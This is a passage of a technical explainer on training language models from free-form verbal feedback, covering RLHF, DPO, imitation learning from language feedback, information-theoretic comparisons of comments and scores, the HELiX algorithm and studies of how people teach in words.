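# Learning from free-form verbal feedback and corrections

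## What it means to learn from verbal feedback

Verbal feedback is free-form language, written or spoken, about a system's behaviour that someone can use to change that behaviour. For example, a reader might complain that a chatbot's summary missed the point, or an operator might tell a robot arm "no, to the right". A customer who gets a useless answer and asks again more curtly is also giving feedback. People routinely correct one another this way, but machine learning has mostly relied on signals that carry less information, such as a score for an answer or a judgement of which of two answers is better.

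*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Capital One and the University of Minnesota, uses the broadest name for the field. It defines verbal reinforcement learning as any method in which an agent receives natural-language feedback from a person, a tool, another model or itself, and uses it to improve what it does next. The survey estimates that the literature has grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred now.

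In an invented example, a tenant writes on a forum that her heating failed for six weeks and that her landlord agreed by email to her request to pay less rent for that period, but the letting agent now demands the full sum. A language model summarises the post as "Tenant had no heating for six weeks and wants to know if she can pay less rent." A reader comments, "You left out that the landlord had already agreed." The omission matters because a written promise changes the advice she needs.

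Comments like this one are common. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to read machine-written summaries of Reddit posts and describe the most important shortcoming of each in their own words. Across 5,000 training examples, 77% of the comments concerned coverage, meaning how well the summary captured the post's important information, 16% concerned factual accuracy, and 5% concerned coherence.

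### The training methods underneath

A language model is a policy, the machine-learning term for a rule that maps a situation to an action. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the steps:

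π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. A model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text only continues documents. For example, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B responding to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated calendar facts.

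Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, each a prompt with a target answer. It raises the probability of each target token given the tokens before it, by minimising the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens). For the rent post, the target would be a good summary. Lambert contrasts this token-by-token imitation with preference training, which works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

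People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. So engineers collect comparison labels and use them to train a reward model, a network that outputs a single number r(x, y), the scalar reward, for a prompt x and an answer y. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when y₁'s reward is higher by 1. Reinforcement learning then samples answers from the language model and shifts probability towards those with high rewards.

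That process can produce strange text that the reward model overrates, since a reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers in its training data. Engineers therefore add a penalty for distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence. KL(p‖q) is the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log(p/q). If one policy gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives each 0.5, the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.37, while the divergence of the second from the first is about 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

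Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that engineers can skip the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form, the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that engineers can minimise directly on pairs:

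−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the other one, π_ref the starting policy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The method, DPO, became standard because it needs no sampling during training.

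All these methods take target answers, numbers or pairs of answers as input. Somebody has to convert a comment such as "You left out that the landlord had already agreed" into one of these forms before the methods can use it.

### What a comment can contain

The least informative feedback is a bare verdict, such as "That's a bad summary," which indicates that something is wrong but not what. A diagnosis identifies the fault, as the rent comment does. A correction supplies what should have been there: "Write that the landlord agreed to the lower rent and the agent is ignoring it." A general rule applies to other answers too: "When you summarise a dispute, include whatever the other side has conceded." An implicit complaint may not mention the summary at all. If the reader writes "so did the landlord ever reply to her?", the system has to infer that this is a criticism.

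Real remarks can belong to more than one of these kinds. The rent comment is phrased as a critique, but it contains the missing fact, so anyone who has the post can work out the correction. It may also imply a rule, which could apply to this post only, to every summary of a dispute, or to every summary. Guessing too broadly is overgeneralisation, but a guess that is too narrow or in the wrong direction also fails the user. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, includes an exchange in which a user answers a long explanation with "be concise". One leading model shortened the explanation. Another mistook the complaint about one answer for a standing rule, replying that it would keep its responses concise from then on without shortening the explanation.

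Educational research has classified feedback for much longer. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) adopts its distinction between verification (whether an answer is right or wrong) and elaboration (everything else). For language models, it divides the content of feedback into four types. Learner status feedback diagnoses what the learner got right or wrong. Goal feedback gives the correct answer or a model solution. Procedural feedback gives instructions for the next attempt. Peripheral feedback explains the task or a related concept, for instance that readers of a forum summary mean to give legal advice. The paper acknowledges that its framework is theoretical, and it includes no experiments to show that models respond differently to the four types. As a reason for caution, it also cites a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, in which feedback made human learners perform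 worse in 38% of cases.

Their scheme does not separate requested comments from unprompted ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this distinction in research on dialogue systems. Earlier work asked users for free text about an answer, while later work looks for feedback that arises unprompted in a conversation. Requested comments are cleaner and come from people who agreed to give them. Unprompted complaints are far more plentiful, but a program must first recognise them as complaints.

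### Where a comment acts

The same feedback can have very different effects depending on when a system uses it, and Tayal and colleagues organise their survey around this difference in timing. If the reader types the rent comment into the chat, the model can revise that summary, but its weights don't change, so the next user with a similar post gets the same omission.

A system can also store a note, such as "in disputes, check whether the other party has already agreed to something", and add it to later prompts. The lesson then lasts beyond the conversation without any training, and a person can read or delete it. According to the survey, a bad note spreads its mistake to every task it is retrieved for, old notes mislead once circumstances change, and finding the right note takes a more elaborate search as the store grows.

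Training on a comment changes the model's weights, so the comment affects all later interactions, including those with people who never saw it and might disagree with it. Nobody can go into the weights and delete the comment. Most of the difficulty in learning from verbal feedback, as opposed to responding to it, comes from changing the weights.

Tayal and colleagues add another role for language, which is to define the task before the agent has acted. A description can specify the agent's goal, what it observes, or the code that computes its reward. This is instruction rather than feedback, since there is no behaviour yet to comment on. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a developer can later turn a user's complaint into an instruction.

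### Four ways into the weights

The most direct way to turn a comment into training data is to have a model rewrite its answer. The model receives the post, its own summary and the comment, and produces a refinement such as "Landlord agreed by email to lower rent for six weeks without heating, but the agent demands full payment." Supervised fine-tuning then uses the post as the prompt and the refinement as the target. Scheurer and colleagues call their version imitation learning from language feedback. The comment never appears in the training example, so any part of it that the refinement doesn't reflect is lost.

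Engineers can instead keep the comment as an input. Each training example then contains the post, the comment and the better summary, so the model can learn how particular criticisms correspond to particular changes. This produces a feedback-conditioned model, and engineers then have to decide what to put in the comment's place when nobody has commented yet.

A token-by-token signal derived from the comment indicates which words of the original summary were at fault. Identifying those words is the credit assignment problem, which a scalar reward handles badly. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out that common reinforcement-learning methods give every token in an answer the same credit. Self-distillation uses the same model twice. In Hübotter and colleagues' version, which *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) builds on, the model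 writes an answer without the feedback, then recomputes its prediction at each position with the feedback in its prompt.

For example, suppose that after "Tenant had no heating for six weeks and", the model gives "wants" a probability of 0.40 and "landlord" 0.05. With the comment in its context, these become 0.10 and 0.30. The log ratios are about −1.4 and +1.8, so training lowers the probability of "wants" and raises that of "landlord". The two predictions barely differ at "heating", so training leaves that word's probability almost unchanged.

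Finally, engineers can reduce the comment to a preference by pairing the refinement, as the preferred answer, with the original summary and training the model on the pair with DPO. The pair doesn't record that the comment was about the landlord's agreement. If the refinement is also longer or more formal, the model may learn length or formality instead. *More Than a Score* (2026), which classifies this literature, mentions a variant that builds such pairs synthetically and limits changes in unrelated contexts to guard against overgeneralisation.

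Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much they compress feedback. Feedback-conditioned modelling compresses it least and can preserve the full critique. Next is self-improvement, which uses verbal judgements to decide which of a model's own outputs become training data. Process supervision follows, turning judgements of each reasoning step into scores and discarding the wording. Preference shaping compresses feedback most, reducing a whole comparison to one scalar. The methods that compress feedback most are easier to scale, particularly when judge models supply the labels.

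The spectrum is useful, with two reservations. The survey places rewritten answers at the top, beside methods that keep the critique, even though the critique is gone by the time training starts. And much of the preference data at the bottom comes from annotators who only ranked answers, so there was no critique to compress. The survey calls its taxonomy an organising lens and acknowledges that many methods fit several places in it. It suggests that rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much a compressed message loses, might measure the loss between critique and scalar, but this has not yet been done.

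### From scripted teachers to large models

*Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) traces the idea of learning language through interaction to Wittgenstein's language games in the 1950s and Terry Winograd's programs around 1972. Modern work on the idea starts with *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016), from Facebook AI Research. Weston built ten kinds of exchange between a teacher and a learner that answers questions about short stories or films. In some, the teacher only said whether the answer was right or wrong. In others, the teacher gave the correct answer ("No, the answer is kitchen"), a hint ("No, they are downstairs") or a reason ("No, because John moved to the bathroom"). A separate reward signal marked some of the correct answers.

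Weston's most influential proposal, forward prediction, fits none of the four routes above because it trains the network to predict the teacher's comment from the question and the learner's answer. Predicting whether the teacher will say "yes, that's right" or "no, the answer is kitchen" requires some information about where Mary is, so the network learns the right answer as a by-product. In the condition with no reward signal, where the teacher still supplied the answer after a mistake, forward prediction reached 98 to 100% on the stories. Imitating only rewarded answers, of which this condition had none, reached 20 to 29%.

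Forward prediction also learned more when the replies contained more information. On the film questions, when only 1% of the learner's answers in the training data were right, it scored 24% from verdicts alone, 42% from hints and 58% when the teacher gave the answer. However, the teachers were scripted, with six stock phrases for praise and six for blame, and the wrong answers in the data were spread evenly. When Weston made half the wrong answers the same word, "bathroom", accuracy on the stories with verdicts alone fell from 93% to 68%. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applied forward prediction to online learning, where the learner updates as the replies come in, and reported a related weakness. If one kind of reply dominates, the model can end up predicting the same thing whatever the input.

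Weston's networks had to learn from scratch what a correction was, but large pretrained models already had some of that understanding. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using an artificial task for which the models had no specific training. They gave GPT-3 models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three particular ones and leave the rest alone. The smallest model produced exactly the right sentence 1.0% of the time, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters 8.7%, and the largest, with 175 billion, 38.5%. The largest model still failed most of the time, but it was accurate enough to make refinement from human comments practical.

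Models have since become far better at following such instructions, and the tests have become harder. Klissarov and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models difficult problems in mathematics, code and logic. A teacher model that knew the solution commented on each failed attempt without revealing it. Larger models gained more from the comments, but even these flagship models of 2025 left many problems unsolved after several rounds. In an approach close to Weston's idea, Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's critiques, so that it could later criticise its own attempts without a teacher. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) cites Weston and combines predicting feedback with reinforcement learning.

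## How much information a comment carries compared with a score

Weston's networks scored higher when they learned from hints than when they were told only whether they were right or wrong, and higher still when the teacher gave the answer. The maximum advantage depends on how many wrong answers are possible. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which a learner must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps, choosing each step from a fixed list. With 5 steps and 10 options for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible chains, and only one is correct.

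### Counting attempts and bits

The table compares four kinds of reply the learner might get after a wrong attempt. Xu and colleagues proved the growth rates, where S is the number of options and L is the number of steps. The last two columns are for the puzzle with 5 steps and 10 options.

| Reply to a wrong attempt | How the difficulty grows | Attempts until correct, at worst | Bits in the first reply |
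|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | S^L | 10⁵ = 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 5 × 9 + 1 = 46 | 0.5 |
| First wrong step and its correction | L | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3.7 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 + 1 = 2 | 16.6 |

With pass or fail, a wrong attempt rules out only one chain, so in the worst case the learner tries all 100,000. If the reply identifies the first wrong step, each failure rules out one option at that step. Each of the five steps has nine wrong options, so the learner fails at most 45 times and succeeds by the 46th attempt. If the reply also corrects the step, one failure is enough to settle it, and the learner fails at most five times. On average, the learner needs about 50,000 attempts with pass or fail, 23.5 when told the first wrong step, and 5.5 when also given its correction.

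Bits measure how much the learner finds out from a reply. A reply that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a reply the learner expected carries almost no information. The expected amount is the average over all possible replies, weighted by probability.

- **Pass or fail.** The guess is right with probability 0.00001. The average is 0.00001 × log₂(100,000) + 0.99999 × log₂(1/0.99999) = 0.000166 + 0.000014, or about 0.0002 bits.
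- **First wrong step.** A verdict on one step, which is wrong nine times in ten, carries 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits. The reply always settles step 1, settles step 2 only if step 1 was right (one time in ten), and so on. The total is 0.47 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.52 bits.
- **First wrong step and its correction.** The right option is one of the nine that the learner did not choose, which adds log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The total is 3.69.
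- **The whole solution.** It picks out one chain from 100,000, so it carries log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, which is everything there is to know.

Later replies can carry more information than the first one, because once only two options remain at a step, a verdict on that step carries a full bit.

The number of options limits how much information a rating or comparison can carry. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses ratings from 1 to 10, which carry at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and comparisons that allow a tie, which carry at most log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits. Ratings have the higher maximum, but people apply a ten-point scale inconsistently. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), comparisons are easier to give and less prone to bias, though each label conveys relatively little. Errors reduce the information further. A two-way comparison that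 matches the person's real preference only 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits instead of 1.

### Learning when the score stays hidden

The puzzle is one case of a general model that Xu and colleagues set out. A learner repeatedly chooses an action from a finite set and receives a piece of text in return. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The reward serves only to measure regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward of the chosen action, added up over T rounds:

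Regret(T) = Σₜ ( R_max − E[r*(Aₜ)] )

A learner that always earns 0.6 when 1.0 is possible has a regret of 0.4 per round. If its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which means it is learning.

The learner tries to discover which hypothesis in a set is the true one, written η*. Each hypothesis η is a text description complete enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback each action would produce. For the forum summaries, one hypothesis might be "the reader wants every concession the landlord made and doesn't mind length".

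A hypothesis verifier is a function ℓ(a, o, η) that returns 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback o on action a, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. It can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but not that it is right. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner calls heads and the reply is "match", the probability can't be 0, but it could still be 0.1 or 0.5. A fuller reply, such as a remark that the coin seems to favour tails, would also count against 0.5.

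The theory rests on three assumptions, and learning breaks down in a different way without each of them.

**The learner can score actions under a hypothesis.** Without this, it could know exactly what the reader wants and still be unable to tell which summary provides it. The scores can be approximate. If they are off by at most δ, the bound on regret grows by about 2δ per round, so an error of 0.05 adds about 100 to the bound over 1,000 rounds.

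The learner has a verifier, without which it could not use a comment to rule anything out. A verifier doesn't help if the text is unrelated to the reward, and Xu and colleagues note that learning is then provably impossible.

**Feedback is unbiased.** Averaged over the comments that the true hypothesis would produce, no other hypothesis may fit better than the true one. This allows random misjudgements, which average out, but not consistent ones. If a reader always complains about length when the real trouble is missing facts, the learner will abandon the true hypothesis and keep shortening its summaries. Xu and colleagues also show that if the verifier's average error is at most Δ, the regret bound gains a term that grows with every round, at a rate proportional to √Δ. Because of the square root, an average error of only 1% can add regret on the order of 10% per round.

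### The transfer eluder dimension

To measure how hard a task is under a given kind of feedback, Xu and colleagues adapt the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that see rewards. An action is still worth trying if some hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far disagree about its reward. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is still worth trying when its turn comes. It is called "transfer" because the evidence comes from text while the disagreement is about reward.

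In symbols, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², with o drawn from the feedback that η′ predicts for aᵢ,

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here ℓ_min(aᵢ) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback, and ε is a tolerance. The sum therefore measures how badly η explains comments that η′ would have generated. If the condition fails, a is ε-transfer independent of the earlier actions. The dimension, dim_TE(ε), is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

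In the puzzle, a failed chain under pass or fail feedback reveals nothing about the other chains, so the dimension can reach 100,000. When the reply identifies the first wrong step, two attempts that fail at the same step with the same option provide the same information. So at most 10 attempts per step count, and the proof gives a limit of 5 × 10 + 1 = 51. This is slightly above the 46 attempts counted earlier because the proof doesn't use the fact that eliminating nine options identifies the tenth. The limit is 5 when the reply includes a correction and 1 when it includes the whole solution.

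Xu and colleagues prove that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback is discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses assign an action different rewards, the verifier can detect the difference from the feedback on that action. The guarantee holds because the learner could always extract the score from the comment and ignore the rest. It doesn't cover comparisons and expert demonstrations, because someone can learn from them which action is better without learning any action's reward.

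A task can be easy even when its dimension is large. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, yet the learner only has to take that action. Xu and colleagues therefore leave open how to measure the least effort a task requires.

### The HELiX algorithm

HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration, turns the theory into a procedure. It begins with all hypotheses and a random action, and then repeats these steps:

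1. Keep the hypotheses whose average verifier loss is within a small tolerance of the best one, and discard the rest permanently.
2. If some action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

Step 3 is deliberately optimistic. Either the action is as good as the hypothesis predicts, or the feedback helps to eliminate that hypothesis. Step 2 stops the learner from exploring after the answer is clear, including when a comment has simply given the best action away. With the three assumptions in place, the regret is at most of the order of

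T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

where N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, and the expression leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The average regret per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss is a squared error, the first factor improves to T^(1/2) and halving takes four times as many. Reducing the dimension from 100,000 to 51, as the first-wrong-step reply does, lowers the bound by a factor of about 44.

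Nobody can list every hypothesis in practice, so Xu and colleagues had a language model approximate the steps. It proposed three hypotheses and a preferred action for each, then scored all three actions under all three hypotheses. Their method, HELiX, chose an action that scored highest under every hypothesis or, if there was none, the action with the highest single score. They tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from late 2024. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and learned after each shot whether it had hit. In Minesweeper, it had 20 moves to uncover all the safe squares. HELiX collected more hidden reward than a baseline that proposed one hypothesis and one action at a time, by a wide margin in Minesweeper.

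HELiX used 4.02 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper, so extra computation could account for part of the gain. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because a version without step 2 used about 4.5 times as many tokens and collected less reward than the full algorithm. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps. These results are encouraging, but they come from small games with exact feedback and don't show how HELiX would handle human criticism or how much it would help newer models.

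### Why real comments carry less

The figure of 3.7 bits applies when the learner understands every correction and every correction is right. Suppose instead that one correction in five leads the learner to a wrong option, because the commenter made a mistake or the learner misread the comment, and that these errors are spread evenly over the other eight options. A correction then carries 1.8 bits about the right option instead of 3.2.

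Besides losing information, a mistaken comment can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis in HELiX, because HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has discarded. The tolerance in step 1 protects against this, but raising it slows learning. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a program that limits the damage in another way. The program helps a user choose among language models by showing pairs of answers, and the user can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". An auxiliary language model decides which candidates fit the remark, and the program gives those candidates a bonus. It caps the bonus in proportion to how far apart the candidates' scores already are, so a misread remark has only a limited effect.

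Comments are also incomplete. A random first attempt at the puzzle has 4.5 wrong steps on average, and a comment on the first of them doesn't cover the others. Scheurer and colleagues asked their annotators for the most important shortcoming of each summary, so smaller faults went unmentioned. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found the same pattern in people who taught a partner by chat which objects were valuable. Many named the best objects ("pink circles") straight away but only later, if at all, said that triangles were worthless. When a comment leaves something out, the learner has to guess whether the teacher thinks it is fine or has not got round to mentioning it.

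### People teaching in their own words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied the feedback people give when they can phrase it however they like. They put online participants into 104 pairs. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, without seeing what the shapes were worth. The other could see the values, which ranged from −10 to 10, and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was, so the second player could explain the whole system in a few sentences.

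Most rounds (63%) contained praise or criticism such as "Not a good move". About a third (34%) contained descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad". Only 6% contained a statement of what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learners improved. That order makes sense, since a learner who knows nothing needs the rules, while praise mostly confirms what a competent learner already does.

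Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The "literal" model reduced each message to a sentiment score and the features the sentiment was about. "Good job" referred to the objects the learner had just collected, "top left" to the objects in that corner, and "yellow" to yellow objects. The model then estimated each feature's value by linear regression on the sentiment scores. The "pragmatic" model added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered its estimate of any feature the teacher didn't mention. The third learner was a small neural network that predicted the values directly from the messages and the learner's actions.

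The researchers paired 148 new participants with these learners and measured each score as a percentage of the best possible one. The literal model averaged 34.7%, the network 35.0%, the pragmatic model 42.8% and the human learners from the original experiment 44.3%. The pragmatic model's two simple assumptions about conversation closed most of the gap between the literal model and the human learners. The comparison slightly favors the human learners because they also saw their score after each round and the models didn't.

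Sumers and colleagues also tested the learners on 100 new levels after giving them only one kind of message at a time. The pragmatic model scored 58.2 from descriptions, 50.4 from praise and criticism, and 31.7 from statements of what the learner should have done. Advice about a corner of one level is of little use in the next, where the corners hold different objects. The neural network misinterpreted negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. Pretrained language models have since made such hand-built word lists and tiny networks unnecessary, but they still have to infer what a speaker means, as the "be concise" exchange in Klissarov and colleagues' paper showed.

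*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) makes a similar inference more explicit in robotics. A user watches a robot make one movement and comments on, for example, its distance from the stove. Because the user could have commented on anything, the choice of topic is itself evidence that distance mattered most. During training, the method compares the comment with a sample of others the user could have made, and favours reward functions under which following the actual comment would bring a larger improvement than following the alternatives.

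### Words against demonstrations

In the puzzle, a complete demonstration beats every comment, partly because the learner faces the same puzzle again and can copy the solution. When the next task is different, the learner has to work out why the demonstrator acted as they did.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compared teaching through messages with teaching by demonstration, using artificial agents that learned to teach one another. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks. As the tasks got harder, agents that used language improved while those that relied on demonstrations got worse. Language was also less affected when teachers weren't very competent. The agents developed the message code themselves, so the result is more about messages as a medium than about human speech.

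Among the human players in *Show or Tell?*, language conveyed more precise information than demonstrations when it succeeded, but demonstrations were more robust when the teacher and learner couldn't see the same things. People who demonstrated used similar strategies whether or not they shared a view with their partner, while people who chatted had to change their wording to fit what their partner could see. People who comment on an AI system often have the same problem, because they may not know what information the system had when it made the mistake.

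### What it costs to ask for words

A comment that carries more information may also take longer to give, but measurements of the extra time differ widely. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and explaining it aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, about five times as long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

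After deciding, the *PERSONAJUDGE* evaluators went back to the beginning and talked through the conversation, the responses and their judgement. In the other study, the annotators had to read difficult material closely to choose an answer, so they had already noticed most of the faults they went on to mark. Detailed feedback takes the least extra effort when people give it while they are reading.

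The passage-marking method also produced an average of 10.4 training pairs per item instead of one, because each disliked passage became a separate synthetic pair, so it was more than nine times faster per pair. But an item's pairs all come from one person's view of two answers, so ten of them almost certainly contain less than ten times the information of an ordinary comparison.

Writing a full answer takes the most time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers at OpenAI estimated that a person needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Each written summary therefore took 6.5 minutes, including the reading. Each comparison took only 2.3 minutes, because the researchers asked for three comparisons per passage and the person had to read it only once.

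### When a score is enough

Those researchers also estimated that each comparison yielded less than one bit of information, while a written summary might yield thousands. Training on comparisons still worked better than training on more written summaries, and the advantage was clearer when they accounted for human time. Most of the information in a summary concerns its exact wording, which has little to do with why it is good. The total amount of information matters less than the amount relevant to the fault the model needs to fix.

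A score is enough when there are few ways to be wrong. If the puzzle had one step with two options, "fail" would identify the right answer, and an explanation would take longer and add nothing. With five steps and ten options for each, comments are faster overall. If a verdict takes one minute and a comment that identifies the first wrong step takes six, finding the answer takes at most about 69 days of non-stop verdicts, compared with four and a half hours of comments.

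Scores also work well when the model already succeeds fairly often. A pass/fail reward, commonly described as one bit, carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a verdict carries an average of 0.08 bits. Training can then stall under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the answers all fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* gives the probability of this as pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the group size and p the chance of success. The paper derives the formula for revised answers, but it holds for any group. With eight answers, the probability is 92% when p is 1% and 0.8% when p is 50%.

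In the same paper, models trained with critiques as well as rewards beat models trained with GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. The critiques only helped if the training method was designed to make the model learn from them. When the researchers simply rewarded good revisions, the model got better at revising after a critique but hardly improved its first attempts.

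A single score works less well when several qualities matter. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains models to imitate human behavior, using judges that can return scores on several dimensions along with criticisms and suggestions. Reducing this feedback to one number can give the same reward to two answers with opposite faults, so the model gets no information about which fault to fix.

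However, users may recognise what they value in a language model's answer but lack the vocabulary to describe it, so Nguyen and colleagues built their program around pairwise choices. A comparison captures that kind of preference better than a forced explanation would. Developers can also collect both, and Scheurer and colleagues got better summaries from comments and comparison labels together than from either alone.

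## Training on answers rewritten to fit the comment

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the method Scheurer and colleagues used on their annotators' comments, fine-tunes a model on answers rewritten to fit a comment. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, so the method depends on getting good rewrites.

### One comment, step by step

For the forum post about the rent, ILF takes five steps.

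1. The language model drafts a summary: "Tenant had no heating for six weeks and wants to know if she can pay less rent."
2. A person comments, "You left out that the landlord had already agreed."
3. A second model, the refiner, receives the post, the draft and the comment, and writes several refinements.
4. A third model, the selector, receives each refinement with the question of whether it incorporates the comment. The refinement's score is the selector's probability of answering "Yes", divided by its combined probability of "Yes" and "No".
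5. Engineers fine-tune the first model with the post as the prompt and the highest-scoring refinement as the target.

The invented scores below show how the selection might go.

| Refinement | P(Yes) | P(No) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Landlord agreed by email to lower rent for six weeks without heating, but the agent demands full payment." | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| "Tenant had no heating for six weeks. The landlord had already agreed." | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
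| "Landlord agreed to restore the heating after six weeks, and the tenant wants to pay less rent." | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The refinement that scores 0.75 repeats the comment without explaining what the landlord agreed to, and the one that scores 0.40 gets the agreement wrong. After fine-tuning, engineers can collect comments on the new model's drafts and repeat the procedure.

### The objective behind the procedure

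ILF aims for a model that gives good answers a high probability. For a post x, the target distribution over summaries y is

p*(y | x) ∝ exp( R(x, y) / τ )

where R is the quality of the summary as people would judge it. The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the best answers, and a lower τ favours them more. Training tries to bring the model π close to this target by minimising the KL divergence between them, averaged over posts:

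KL(p* ‖ π) = Σ p*(y | x) log p*(y | x) − Σ p*(y | x) log π(y | x)

Both sums run over all possible summaries. The first doesn't depend on the model's weights, so training only has to minimise −Σ p*(y | x) log π(y | x), which is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on summaries drawn from p*.

Nobody can draw answers from p* directly, because that would mean scoring every possible summary. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from another distribution, q, and giving each sample the weight p*/q to correct for the difference. The method works best when q is close to p*, and this is where the comment helps. ILF's q is the chain of draft, comment and refinement:

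q(y | x) = Σ π(y₀ | x) × p(f | x, y₀) × ρ(y | x, y₀, f)

Here y₀ is a draft, f a comment on it and ρ the refiner, and the sum runs over all drafts and comments. A summary written in response to a good comment is more likely to be good than a fresh draft. With refinements y₁ to y_N, the loss becomes

loss ≈ −Σᵢ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x), with wᵢ ∝ p*(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

and the weights scaled to add up to 1. Three approximations turn this formula into the procedure above.

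Scheurer and colleagues treat q as constant. They can't calculate it, since many different drafts and comments could have led to the same refinement. Dividing by q would correct for the refiner's habits. For example, if the refiner produces one wording four times as often as another, each copy of the common wording should count a quarter as much. They justify treating q as constant by arguing that good human comments make all the refinements equally good, but q measures how often the refiner produces a refinement.

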